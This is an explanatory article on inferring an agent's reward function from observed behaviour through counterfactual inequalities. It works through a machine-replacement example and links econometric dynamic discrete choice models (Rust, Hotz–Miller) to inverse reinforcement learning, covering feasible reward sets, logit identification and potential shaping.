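# Identifying an agent's reward function from observed behaviour using counterfactual inequalities

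## Inferring an objective from choices

Inferring a reward function from behaviour means working out what an agent wants from a record of what it did. The agent can be anything that makes decisions over time, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a program. Its reward function gives the payoff for each action in each situation. Economists usually call this a profit or utility function. The observer sees the situations and the actions but not the payoffs.

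The inference depends on the assumption that the agent chooses well. If it does, its actual behaviour was worth at least as much to it as any available alternative. Each comparison with an alternative rules out any reward function under which that alternative would have been better. These comparisons are called counterfactual inequalities because one side of each concerns behaviour that never took place.

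### A manager and an ageing machine

A manager owns one machine. Each period she either keeps it and pays for maintenance, which costs more as the machine ages, or replaces it for a lump sum. An observer wants to infer the two costs from a log of the machine's age and the manager's decision in each period. *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition* (Bajari, Benkard and Levin, 2007) uses this example, which is simplified from a study of real engines, *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987).

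The *state* s is the part of the current situation that affects the decision, here the machine's age, which runs from 1 to some maximum. The *action* a is 0 for keeping the machine and 1 for replacing it. The *transition probabilities* P(s′|s,a) give the chance of each possible next state. In this example the next state is certain, because a kept machine is one period older next time (or stays at the maximum age if already there) and a replaced one starts again at age 1. The *reward* r(s,a;θ) is −μs for keeping and −R for replacing, where μ is the maintenance cost per unit of age and R is the replacement cost. Both are unknown, and θ = (μ, R).

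The model also needs a *private shock*, a part of the payoff that the manager sees before she acts and the observer never sees. For example, the mechanic may be ill this month, or a supplier may be offering a discount. The shock to the payoff from keeping the engine is ν(0), and the shock to the payoff from replacing it is ν(1). Without these shocks, the best decision at a given age would always be the same (ties aside), but in real records the decisions vary. Shum's *Lecture notes* on the bus study give the example of a manager who replaces an engine with 20,000 miles on it on one occasion and keeps one with the same mileage on another. With the shocks included, the manager can be following a definite rule that looks random to the observer, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

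That rule is her *policy*, π. It gives an action for every combination of age and shocks, but the observer sees only the probability of replacement at each age. In this example, the best policy is to replace the machine whenever ν(1) − ν(0) exceeds a cutoff, which is lower for older machines.

Two definitions remain. The *discount factor* β, between 0 and 1, is the weight on a payoff one period later. At β = 0.9, a dollar ten periods away counts for about 35 cents today. The *value* of a policy from a given state is the expected sum of discounted payoffs from following it, private shocks included:

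$$V(s;\pi,\theta) = E_{\nu}\Big[\, r(s,a;\theta) + \nu(a) + \beta \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V(s';\pi,\theta) \Big], \qquad a = \pi(s,\nu).$$

In words, the value of being in state s is today's payoff plus the discounted value of the state that today's action leads to, averaged over the shocks. V appears on both sides because tomorrow's value is calculated in the same way as today's. The equation holds for any policy, so an observer can use it to value even behaviour that no sensible manager would choose.

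### The counterfactual inequality

If the manager's policy π is the best available to her, then for every state s and every alternative policy π′,

$$V(s;\pi,\theta) \;\geq\; V(s;\pi',\theta).$$

The same θ appears on both sides of the inequality. If an observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the distribution of the shocks, then θ is the only unknown, so each comparison with an alternative policy restricts the possible costs.

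The log contains neither side of this inequality because nobody recorded the payoffs. But for the left side, the observer only needs to know how often the manager replaced the machine and at what ages she kept it, which the log shows. The log has no such history for π′. If the manager tends to replace the machine at around age eight, her records don't show the sequence of ages and replacements that would have followed from regularly replacing it at five. The observer has to construct that sequence from the transition probabilities, usually by simulation.

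This can fail when π′ leads to states that the agent never visited, because the data may contain nothing about what happens there. Bajari and colleagues suggest either extrapolating from an assumed functional form, which makes the result depend on that assumption, or dropping the conditions for those states, which loses some information.

In the machine example the arithmetic is simple enough to write out. Starting from a given age, let N be the expected discounted number of replacements under the observed policy. Let A be the expected discounted sum of the ages at which the manager keeps the machine, and Z the expected discounted sum of the shocks attached to the actions she takes. Primes mark the same quantities for the alternative. The value of the observed policy is then −RN − μA + Z, and the inequality becomes

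$$R\,(N'-N) + \mu\,(A'-A) \;\geq\; Z'-Z.$$

None of the six quantities depends on the costs once the two policies are fixed. For any given μ, the inequality for an alternative with more replacements and less maintenance than the manager chose gives a lower bound on R, because replacement must be expensive enough to explain why she didn't do it more often. An alternative with fewer replacements and more maintenance gives an upper bound, because she would have kept her machines longer if R were high enough.

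Much of the appeal of the inequality approach is that the observer never has to solve the manager's problem. Finding the best policy for a candidate θ can take a lot of computation, whereas evaluating a policy that is already specified takes much less.

### Identification and estimation

Suppose the log went on forever, so that the observer knew the exact probability of replacement at every age. The question of identification is whether those probabilities would determine the costs. Rawat and Rust put it as whether one can invert the mapping from preferences, beliefs and discount factor to behaviour. The answer does not depend on how many observations anyone actually has.

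A short log creates a separate problem, estimation error. Bajari and colleagues simulated the machine problem with a true replacement cost, R, of 4 and applied their estimator to 500 artificial data sets of each size. The estimates of R had a standard deviation of 2.35 with 50 observations, too large for any single estimate to be of much use, and 0.53 with 400. More data helps in this case because the model they simulated identifies the two costs.

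An observer cannot determine the scale of the private shocks from the manager's choices, however many are recorded. Doubling μ, R and every shock doubles the value of every policy, so the policies keep the same ranking and the manager behaves exactly as before. Analysts therefore usually fix the scale of the shocks by assumption. In this example, Bajari and colleagues treat the shocks' whole distribution as known.

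The *identified set* contains every θ that is consistent with unlimited data and the stated assumptions. For the inequalities it is

$$\Theta_0 = \{\theta : V(s;\pi,\theta) \geq V(s;\pi',\theta) \text{ for all } s \text{ and all } \pi'\}.$$

If Θ₀ has a single member, the reward is *point identified*. Otherwise it is only partially identified, and the observer can narrow it down only to the set Θ₀. The size of that set depends heavily on what the observer assumes about the form of the reward. The version with two cost parameters is very restrictive. If the payoff for each of two actions at each of five ages is instead a free number, there are ten unknowns and only five replacement probabilities to determine them. Economists often deal with this by assuming that the reward for one action is known in every state, which here leaves five unknowns. Rawat and Rust warn that if the assumed values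 are wrong, the model can still fit the behaviour perfectly while the remaining rewards come out wrong as well.

A set can still be useful. An upper limit on the replacement cost may be enough to decide whether a subsidy would change the manager's behaviour.

Θ₀ is defined using every alternative policy. With continuous shocks there are infinitely many, so in practice the analyst picks some of them. The parameters that satisfy the chosen inequalities form a set Θ_K, which always contains Θ₀ because it has to meet fewer conditions, and which can be much larger. For example, suppose an observer only tries alternatives with more replacements and less maintenance than the manager chose. Each resulting inequality puts a lower bound on R, so for any given μ a replacement cost of a million satisfies them all. The full set of inequalities would rule out that cost, because the manager should then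 have replaced far less often than she did.

If a wide range of rewards survives the inequalities an observer checked, the behaviour may really be uninformative, or she may have chosen poor alternatives. A longer log would not help in either case, but a better list of alternatives would help in the second. Bajari and colleagues account for this in the conditions for their estimator. The analyst can pick inequalities by any method and the estimator will still be consistent (it will converge on the truth as data accumulates), provided that the inequalities the method can pick are rich enough to identify the parameters. That condition is easy to overlook and not always simple to check.

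### Two literatures with one problem

The bus engines belonged to the Madison Metropolitan Bus Company in Wisconsin, where Harold Zurcher was superintendent of maintenance. Zurcher gave Rust records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a repair diary. Rust knew roughly what it cost to replace an engine, but he had no figures for routine maintenance or breakdowns, and nobody had figures for the goodwill the company lost when a bus broke down with passengers on board. He therefore tried to infer these costs from when Zurcher replaced engines.

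One pattern in the records illustrates the inference without mathematics. Replacing an engine cost about $9,500 on the newer buses and about $7,500 on a group bought in 1975. Yet Zurcher replaced the engines in the newer buses earlier, by 57,600 miles on average. Rust reasoned that if Zurcher knew what he was doing, the running costs of the newer buses must have been rising faster. Rust gave two reasons to think he did know. Zurcher had more than 20 years of experience in the job, and he presumably wanted to keep it. Still, Rust treated optimal behaviour as a hypothesis to test.

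Rust wanted the costs so that he could derive a demand curve for replacement investment from individual decisions. In a footnote he described his task as the "inverse" of the usual one in operations research, which starts from known costs and looks for the best maintenance schedule. His method solved Zurcher's decision problem for each candidate set of costs and searched for the set whose predicted choices best fitted the data. This works for Zurcher's buses but becomes slow as the number of states grows.

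Hotz and Miller (1993), in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, found a way to avoid most of this work. They used how often people choose each action in each state to recover how much those people value the future, instead of solving the problem repeatedly. They applied the method to parents' decisions about contraception and fertility.

Bajari and colleagues extended the two-step idea to competing firms, where solving the model means finding an equilibrium and there may be many. They also allowed for continuous decisions, such as how much to invest, and introduced the formulation of the second step as a search for parameters that violate the inequalities as little as possible. They wanted to estimate the costs of entering or leaving a market, the costs of adjusting investment, and the returns to advertising or research, which many arguments about economic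 policy depend on.

Economists in this tradition mostly want the reward function to predict behaviour under conditions that have not yet occurred. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world. The rate has varied so little that economists can't predict the effect of a cut from past data alone. Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car owners want and computed how they would respond to other taxes. They predicted that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on fuel would make most citizens better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

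Computer scientists approached the problem through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward that its designers supply. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the inverse problem of extracting the reward from observed, optimal behaviour. They wanted to find out what a natural system, such as a foraging animal, is optimising, and to give a machine a reward function from which it could learn to act well. The second aim reflected their view that a reward often describes a task more compactly than a full list of what to do in every state.

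The second use has dominated since, largely because rewards are hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Abbeel and Ng, uses driving as an example, since most people can demonstrate it but few could specify exactly how a driver should trade off speed against other concerns. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent.

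The two groups long worked separately. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows that their standard models are the same probabilistic model under different names, given matching assumptions about randomness in choice. Both groups also faced the problem that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal, which Ng and Russell called degeneracy. How much this matters depends on how the reward will be used. Someone who only wants a car to drive as an expert did on the same roads can use any reward that reproduces the expert's driving. Fewer rewards will do for an economist predicting the effect of a new tax, because two rewards that explain today's behaviour equally well may imply different behaviour once the environment changes.

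## The rewards that make an observed policy optimal

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour, which is easiest to see when there are no private shocks. Suppose the manager's payoff depends only on the machine's age and her action, and the observer knows her action at every age, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. The observer then has nothing to estimate and only needs to find every reward that would make her policy at least as good as every other policy.

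### Ng and Russell's condition

Ng and Russell solved this problem for finitely many states and actions in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the agent always takes the same action in a given state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Ng and Russell also assumed that the reward depends only on the state. The reward r is then a list with one number per state.

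The condition uses two kinds of matrix. Row s of P_obs holds the probability of each next state when the agent takes its observed action in state s. Row s of P_a holds the same probabilities for action a. The agent collects r(s) now and continues from whichever state comes next, so its values satisfy V = r + βP_obs V. Solving for V gives

$$V = (I - \beta P_{obs})^{-1} r,$$

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + βP_obs + β²P_obs² + …, so its entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of periods that the agent will spend in s′ if it starts in s. Multiplying by r adds up the rewards over those periods.

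Now let the agent depart from its policy once. In state s it takes action a, and from the next period on it returns to the observed policy. Today's reward is r(s) in either case, so only the next state changes. The deviation doesn't pay if the observed action leads, on average, to states worth at least as much, which means P_obs V ≥ P_a V in every row. Substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

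$$(P_{obs} - P_a)(I - \beta P_{obs})^{-1} r \;\geq\; 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

The inverse turns rewards into values, and P_obs − P_a measures how the deviation changes the chances of reaching each state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides by Oh, derives the condition the same way. Each row is a separate inequality. With S states and A actions, S(A − 1) of them matter, because a row reduces to 0 ≥ 0 when a is the action the agent already takes in that state.

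### Why one-step deviations are enough

The condition also covers permanent changes in behaviour. For example, an investment might lose money by itself but pay off if the agent then changes what it does next. That follow-up would be a profitable one-step deviation in the state that the investment leads to, so the condition would already fail there.

The general argument works backwards. Take any alternative policy π′ and suppose that no one-step deviation from the observed policy is profitable in any state. Following π′ for one period and then returning to the observed policy is worth at most V. If the agent follows π′ for two periods, the second is a one-step deviation from whatever state it has reached, so returning one period earlier would be at least as good. That leaves a single period of π′, which is worth at most V. The same reasoning applies to any number of periods n. The difference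 between returning after n periods and never returning shrinks with βⁿ, so following π′ forever is also worth at most V.

Rawat and Rust describe how policy iteration, an algorithm Howard published in 1960, relies on the same fact. It computes the value of a policy, then switches to the best one-step deviation in each state. It repeats these steps until no deviation improves on the policy, which means the policy is optimal.

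One can also write the comparison with π′ exactly. Let L(s,a) be the loss from taking a once in state s and then returning to the observed policy, and let N′(s,s′) be the expected discounted number of periods in s′ when the agent starts in s and follows π′. Then

$$V(s;\pi) - V(s;\pi') = \sum_{s'} N'(s,s')\, L(s',\pi'(s')).$$

Every counterfactual inequality for a complete policy is therefore a weighted sum of one-step inequalities, with nonnegative weights. If every one-step loss is at least zero, so is the sum. But for a single alternative policy, the sum can be positive even when one of the losses is negative, so comparing the observed behaviour with that policy as a whole can reveal less than checking each of its one-step deviations separately.

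Using one-step deviations also greatly reduces the number of inequalities to check. With 20 states and two actions, there are 1,048,576 deterministic policies but only 20 one-step inequalities. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) call listing every policy "The Hard Way". However, the one-step inequalities must hold in every state, including states that the agent never reaches under its own policy.

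### A cone of rewards

Each inequality is linear in r and has zero on its right-hand side. If two rewards satisfy all the inequalities, so do their sum and any positive multiple of either. The solutions therefore form a *convex cone*, which in two dimensions is usually a wedge with its tip at zero.

Any constant reward, including zero, is always a solution because it gives the agent no reason to prefer another policy. If the reward can depend on the action, Cao and colleagues give another unhelpful solution, which assigns any positive number to the action the agent takes in each state and zero to the rest. This reward explains why the manager replaces old machines only by saying that she likes replacing them.

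Better data would not remove these solutions. Cao and colleagues conclude that without shocks, very little can be said about the underlying reward, since the observer learns only that the chosen actions are among the best available. Ng and Russell addressed this ambiguity by selecting the solution that most favours the observed policy over its alternatives, but this only chooses a reward within the cone without making the cone smaller.

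### A machine with two ages

The machine example shows how many reward functions a more specific model can rule out. A machine is either new (s = 1) or old (s = 2). If the manager keeps it, she pays μs (μ when it is new, 2μ when it is old) and has an old machine next period. If she replaces it, she pays R and has a new machine next period. The discount factor is 0.9. She keeps new machines and replaces old ones.

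Under Ng and Russell's state-only condition, the observer would have to conclude that she doesn't care whether her machine is new or old. Replacing a new machine would give her another new one next period instead of an old one. If the reward depends only on the machine's age, her decision not to replace it implies that an old machine is worth at least as much as a new one. But she replaces old machines, which implies that a new machine is worth at least as much as an old one. The two values must therefore be equal, which happens only if r(1) = r(2). She actually keeps new machines because of the price of replacing them, which a state-only reward can't include.

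If the reward depends on the action too, today's payoffs no longer cancel. The condition becomes r_obs + βP_obs V ≥ r_a + βP_a V, where r_obs and r_a list the rewards from the observed action and from action a in each state, and V = (I − βP_obs)⁻¹ r_obs. In this example the two values satisfy V(1) = −μ + 0.9V(2) and V(2) = −R + 0.9V(1), so

$$V(1) = -\frac{\mu + 0.9R}{0.19}, \qquad V(2) = -\frac{R + 0.9\mu}{0.19}.$$

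Suppose she replaced a new machine once. She would pay R and have a new machine again next period, so the replacement is unprofitable if V(1) ≥ −R + 0.9V(1), or 0.1V(1) ≥ −R. Substituting for V(1) gives 0.1μ + 0.09R ≤ 0.19R, which simplifies to μ ≤ R.

If she instead kept an old machine once, she would pay 2μ and have an old machine again. This is unprofitable if 0.1V(2) ≥ −2μ. Substituting for V(2) gives 0.1R + 0.09μ ≤ 0.38μ, or R ≤ 2.9μ. Together,

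$$\mu \;\leq\; R \;\leq\; 2.9\mu.$$

This is the whole identified set for the two costs. It is a wedge between two lines that meet where both costs are zero, so the manager's behaviour restricts only the ratio of the costs. If the observer knows from invoices that μ is $1,000, then R is between $1,000 and $2,900.

The upper limit also depends on the discount factor β. In general it is (2 + β)μ, so an observer who wrongly assumed β = 0.5 would calculate it as 2.5μ.

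Since the zero reward always satisfies the inequalities, they can never prove on their own that an agent chose badly, but an outside restriction on the reward can make this possible. For a manager who replaces new machines and keeps old ones, the same calculation requires 2μ ≤ R ≤ 1.9μ, which no positive μ satisfies. Either wear and tear costs her nothing or even earns her money, or she is not choosing well. An observer who is confident that maintenance costs something can therefore conclude that she is not choosing well.

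### What each alternative policy rules out

This example has four deterministic policies, so the manager has three alternatives to the one she follows. If the machine starts out new and she never replaces it, she pays μ in the first period and 2μ in every later period, for a total of 19μ. If she always replaces it, she pays R every period, for a total of 10R. She could also replace new machines and keep old ones. An observer who compares the manager's policy with each of these alternatives obtains the following limits.

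| Alternative policy | Starting with a new machine | Starting with an old machine |
|---|---|---|
| Never replace | R ≤ 2.9μ | R ≤ 2.9μ |
| Always replace | R ≥ μ | R ≥ μ |
| Replace when new, keep when old | R ≥ μ | R ≤ 2.9μ |

The weighted-sum formula explains the pattern. "Never replace" differs from the manager's policy only when the machine is old, so comparing the two tests only her decision about old machines. An observer who made only this comparison could not rule out a replacement cost of zero, even though a manager who could replace machines for free would do so every period. "Always replace" tests only her decision about new machines, so it puts no upper limit on the replacement cost R.

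The observer can get both limits by comparing her policy with the one that reverses both of her decisions, but only by comparing them from both starting ages. If the first machine is new, the reversed policy replaces the machine every period. No machine ever gets old, so this comparison gives no information about her decision to replace old machines.

### The feasible reward set

Much of the IRL literature has looked for rules that select one reward from the cone. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) instead studied the whole set, which they called the *feasible reward set*. This is the identified set for a reward that can take any value for each state and action. They studied the whole set because the effect of a data error on a single selected reward depends on the rule that selected it.

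They credit Ng and Russell with the description of the set by inequalities and add an explicit formula. A reward is feasible exactly when one can write it as

$$r(s,a) = V(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)V(s') - \zeta(s,a),$$

where V is any function of the state and ζ is a penalty that is zero for actions the agent takes and zero or more for the others. V turns out to be the value of the observed policy, and ζ the loss from a one-step deviation. Changing V is an instance of potential shaping, which alters the reward but leaves optimal behaviour as it was.

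For example, suppose the manager's true costs are μ = 1 and R = 2. The penalties are then about 0.53 for replacing a new machine and 0.47 for keeping an old one. Setting V to zero with the same penalties gives a reward that is zero for everything the manager does and minus the penalty for anything else. Her policy is still optimal, but the reward no longer reflects the maintenance and replacement costs. The model with two cost parameters excludes this reward because it assumes that maintenance cost is proportional to age and that replacement costs the same at either age.

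### When the policy and transitions are estimates

In practice an observer has to estimate both the policy and the transition probabilities, and errors in either one shift the set. The 2021 paper treats the true and estimated sets as close if every reward in each has a near neighbour in the other. For any reward r in the true set, Metelli and colleagues show that the estimated set contains some r̂ with

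$$|r(s,a) - \hat r(s,a)| \;\leq\; \zeta(s,a)\,\mathbf{1}\{a \text{ unused in } s \text{ but believed used}\} + \beta \Big|\sum_{s'} \big(P(s'|s,a) - \hat P(s'|s,a)\big)V(s')\Big|.$$

Here **1**{·} is one if the statement in braces is true and zero otherwise. The term with V is the effect of errors in the transition probabilities. It tends to matter more for patient agents, because values can be as large as the biggest reward divided by 1 − β.

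A small error in the transition probabilities has little effect on the limits on R in the machine example. Suppose the observer wrongly believes that a new machine has a 10 percent chance of still being new after a period of use. The lower limit stays at μ, and the upper limit rises from 2.9μ to about 2.99μ.

*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) proved that this kind of stability holds generally in problems with a fixed number of periods and rewards between −1 and 1. It measured the distance between two sets of rewards by the largest gap from any reward in one to its nearest neighbour in the other. If there are ten periods, the record of which actions the agent uses is correct, and the errors in the transition probabilities sum to at most 0.01 for each state and action, this distance is at most about 0.18.

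The result depends on letting the reward vary freely with the state, the action and the period. In the counterexample for state-only rewards, an agent chooses between two actions that lead to a good state, worth 1, or a bad state, worth −1. One action gives even odds, and the agent picks the other, which reaches the good state with probability slightly above one half. If the observer estimates that probability as slightly below one half, he must conclude that the agent likes the bad state at least as much as the good one. The estimated set of rewards is then at least 1 away from the true set, however small the estimation error. If the reward could depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the chosen action would offset the error. Restricting the reward can therefore narrow the set while making it much more sensitive to estimation error.

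The 2023 paper also derives how much data any method needs in the worst case. The number of samples grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error requires four times as many. Doubling the number of periods quadruples the samples needed if the transition probabilities are the same in every period, and multiplies them by eight if the probabilities can vary. Sampling every action in every state equally often achieves this rate, up to logarithmic factors. But this requires an observer who can try any action in any state and observe the result, which nobody could do with Zurcher's buses. For fixed data sets, *Reward Compatibility* (2025) credits Lazzati and others with identifying the tightest learnable subset and superset of the feasible set. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli wrote in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) that no existing algorithm for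 estimating the feasible set could handle large state spaces.

Errors about the policy have a different effect because, as Metelli and colleagues note in the 2023 paper, it matters whether the agent ever takes an action in a given state, but not how often. An agent without shocks takes two different actions in the same state only if they are exactly equally good. If a clerk mistakenly records that the manager once kept an old machine, the observer has to conclude that R = 2.9μ exactly, and the wedge collapses to a line. The observer would reach the same conclusion if the records showed her keeping old machines half the time.

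## What choice probabilities add to the inequalities

Without private shocks, it matters only whether the manager ever keeps an old machine, but with them, how often she keeps one is informative too. A manager who replaces 40 percent of her old machines must be closer to indifference than one who replaces 10 percent, because a smaller shock is enough to change her mind. An observer who knows the distribution of the shocks can calculate how close she is, which turns the inequality into an equation.

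### From frequencies to value differences

Let the *action value* Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in state s and choosing well afterwards, before counting today's shock:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)V(s').$$

The manager replaces her machine when ν(1) − ν(0) exceeds Q(s,0) − Q(s,1). The larger this difference in action values, the less often she replaces it, so each replacement probability corresponds to exactly one difference.

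With three or more actions, a single choice probability no longer determines the difference between two action values. How often a commuter takes the bus, for example, depends on how it compares with both the train and the car. Hotz and Miller proved in *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models* that all the choice probabilities in a state together still determine all the differences in action values, a result known as the Hotz–Miller inversion.

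The inversion requires an assumed distribution for the shocks. Suppose the manager replaces new machines with probability 0.1 and old ones with probability 0.4. If the difference between her two shocks follows a logistic distribution, the gaps are 2.20 and 0.41. With a normal distribution of the same variance, they are 2.32 and 0.46. The observer can't determine from the choices which distribution is right unless he restricts the rewards. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) showed that for any assumed distribution, there are rewards that fit the same data.

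### The logit case

Economists usually assume that the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, also called type I extreme value. With a scale of one, this distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.28. The probability that action a's total payoff, including the shock, is below x is then exp(−e^{−(x−q_a)}), where q_a is Q(s,a) minus about 0.58, the constant that makes the average shock zero.

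Action a is the best choice if its total equals some x and every other total is below x. Multiplying the density of the first event by the probabilities of the others and adding up over x gives

$$\pi(a|s) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{q_a - x} \exp\Big(-e^{-x}\sum_b e^{q_b}\Big)dx = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)}}.$$

Substituting u = e^{−x} turns the integral into that of a simple exponential, and the constant cancels. This is the *logit* or *softmax* rule. Differences in log probabilities are therefore equal to differences in action values. The average payoff from the best action also has a simple form, V(s) = log Σ_b e^{Q(s,b)}, so for every action

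$$V(s) = Q(s,a) - \log \pi(a|s).$$

The value of a state is the value of any one action plus an extra amount for being free to choose another action. This amount is larger for actions the agent rarely picks.

This identity can greatly reduce computation. Hotz and Miller illustrate it with a couple deciding when to choose sterilisation, which they cannot reverse. To value sterilisation, the observer only has to add up the expected utility from the children the couple already have. The value of reaching the next period still fertile is then the value of choosing sterilisation in that period, minus the log of the probability that they choose it. The observer can estimate that probability from other couples' choices and doesn't need to work through any later decisions. *A simulation estimator for dynamic models of discrete choice* (Hotz, Miller and colleagues, 1994) uses simulation to extend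 the approach to problems without such a final action.

### The machine with logit shocks

For the machine with two ages, the action values are Q(s,1) = −R + βV(1) for replacing and Q(s,0) = −μs + βV(2) for keeping. The logit rule then gives

$$\log\frac{\pi(1|s)}{\pi(0|s)} = \mu s - R + \beta\,[V(1)-V(2)].$$

With replacement probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, the left side is −2.20 for a new machine and −0.41 for an old one. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels R and both value terms, leaving μ ≈ 1.79.

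To find R, the observer needs V(1) − V(2). Because replacement has the same action value at both ages, the identity for V gives V(1) − V(2) = log 0.4 − log 0.1 ≈ 1.39. Substituting this into the equation for a new machine gives

$$R \approx 3.99 + 1.39\beta,$$

or about 5.24 when β = 0.9.

These costs are in units of the shock scale, but their ratio doesn't depend on that scale. If μ is known from invoices to be $1,000, then R is about $2,920. Without shocks, the observer could only say that R was between $1,000 and $2,900. The new estimate is slightly above that range because a manager with these costs would never replace a machine without shocks, and she replaces four in ten old machines only because of them.

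If the manager ignores the future (β = 0), the same log gives R ≈ 3.99. A patient manager gains more from having a new machine, so it takes a higher replacement cost to explain why she doesn't buy one more often. Both versions reproduce the two probabilities exactly, so we can't tell from the log which manager produced it.

### The same equations in maximum-entropy IRL

Computer scientists reached the logit rule without private shocks. In maximum-entropy IRL, the agent deliberately randomises. She receives her reward plus a bonus equal to the *entropy* of her choice, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is largest when she picks all actions equally often. In each state she therefore chooses probabilities to maximise

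$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)Q(s,a) - \sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s).$$

At the maximum, Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) is the same for every action, since otherwise she could gain by shifting probability between actions. The probabilities are therefore proportional to e^{Q(s,a)}, as in the logit rule. The maximum is log Σ_a e^{Q(s,a)}, which is the same formula for V.

Kang proves that the logit model and maximum-entropy IRL give the same action values, policy and distribution of recorded histories, provided that the logit shocks have mean zero and scale one and the entropy bonus has a weight of one. The models differ only in why the agent's behaviour varies, which is because of payoffs the observer can't see in the logit model and a preference for randomness in maximum-entropy IRL. The observer can't tell from recorded states and actions which explanation is right, so any identification result that economists prove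 for the logit model also applies to maximum-entropy IRL.

The equivalence does not cover every method with "maximum entropy" in its name. Some assume that the probability of a whole history rises exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues point out that this assumption implicitly treats the agent as myopic, because the probability of an action then depends on its immediate reward, not on the value of the states it leads to.

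### One free number per state

The calculation for the machine relied on the cost formula. Without that formula, there are again more unknown rewards than equations. With |S| states and |A| actions, there are |S||A| rewards but only |S|(|A| − 1) equations, because the probabilities in each state sum to one. For the machine, that means four unknown rewards and two equations.

The logit identities show what is missing. Combining them with the definition of Q gives

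$$r(s,a) = \log\pi(a|s) + V(s) - \beta\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s').$$

The observer knows everything on the right except V. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any function V, the formula gives the only reward that has V as its value function and the observed policy as its optimal policy. The formula for agents without shocks was almost the same, but had an unknown penalty −ζ(s,a) in place of log π(a|s). The observer can therefore work out the size of every penalty from the choice probabilities, instead of knowing only its sign.

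The remaining freedom is exactly potential shaping. Suppose two rewards r₁ and r₂ produce the same choice probabilities, and let V₁ and V₂ be their values. Subtracting one version of the formula from the other cancels the log probabilities. With Φ = V₁ − V₂, this leaves

$$r_2(s,a) = r_1(s,a) + \beta\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Conversely, shaping any reward r with any Φ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, because it shifts every action value in a state by the same amount. This follows because subtracting Φ(s) from Q(s,a) and V(s) gives the only solution to the equations for the shaped reward.

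Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that shaping preserves optimal behaviour in problems without shocks. In those problems, however, rewards that fit the same policy can differ by more than shaping, because the penalties can vary too. Magnac and Thesmar showed that in the economists' model, exactly one set of rewards fits the choices once the observer fixes the discount factor, the shock distribution and the payoffs of one reference action.

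Shaping does not affect comparisons between policies that start from the same state. Along any history, each βΦ(s′) added in one period cancels the Φ(s′) subtracted in the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state, so every policy's value changes by the same amount. The observer can therefore calculate how much better one policy is than another without knowing the reward, as long as the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same.

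van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, make use of this by treating log π(a|s) itself as the reward, which amounts to setting V to zero. For the machine, this stand-in reward is log 0.9 for keeping a new machine and log 0.1 for replacing it. Compare never replacing with always replacing, starting from a new machine and ignoring the shocks. With the stand-in reward the two policies are worth −4.70 and −23.03. With the cost formula they are worth −34.04 and −52.37. In both cases, never replacing is better by 18.32.

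### What it means to set one payoff to zero

Economists usually remove the remaining freedom by assuming that one action, often called the anchor, pays zero in every state. If that action is a₀, the formula for the reward becomes an equation for V alone:

$$V(s) = -\log\pi(a_0|s) + \beta\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a_0)V(s').$$

This equation is linear and has a single solution. For example, if replacing the machine pays zero, then V(1) = 2.30 + 0.9V(1), so V(1) = 23.03. The value of an old machine and the payoffs from keeping machines then follow from V(1).

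The choice of anchor matters. All four of the rewards below produce replacement probabilities of exactly 0.1 and 0.4 when β = 0.9.

| Reward | Keep new | Replace new | Keep old | Replace old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost formula | −1.79 | −5.24 | −3.58 | −5.24 |
| Replacing pays zero | 3.44 | 0 | 1.65 | 0 |
| Keeping pays zero | 0 | −1.83 | 0 | −0.04 |
| Log choice probability | −0.11 | −2.30 | −0.51 | −0.92 |

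If the cost formula is true, setting the payoff of replacement to zero does little harm. Replacement costs the same at both ages, so the assumption only adds 5.24 to every payoff, and the difference between keeping a new machine and keeping an old one is still 1.79. Setting the payoff of keeping to zero is much worse because it hides the maintenance costs. The observer would conclude that replacing an old machine costs almost nothing and that replacing a new one costs 1.83.

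Kang calls the zero-payoff assumption a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit the behaviour that the model can fit. But Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2025) warn in *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* that it can affect other estimates and predictions about changed conditions. Outside data can replace the assumption. Hao and colleagues mention studies by Kalouptsidi that used external figures on entry costs and scrap values.

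Another option is to restrict the reward's form, and the data can sometimes reject such a restriction. If the machine's payoff depended only on its age, the difference in value between replacing and keeping it would be β[V(1) − V(2)] at both ages. The manager would then replace new and old machines equally often, but she does not.

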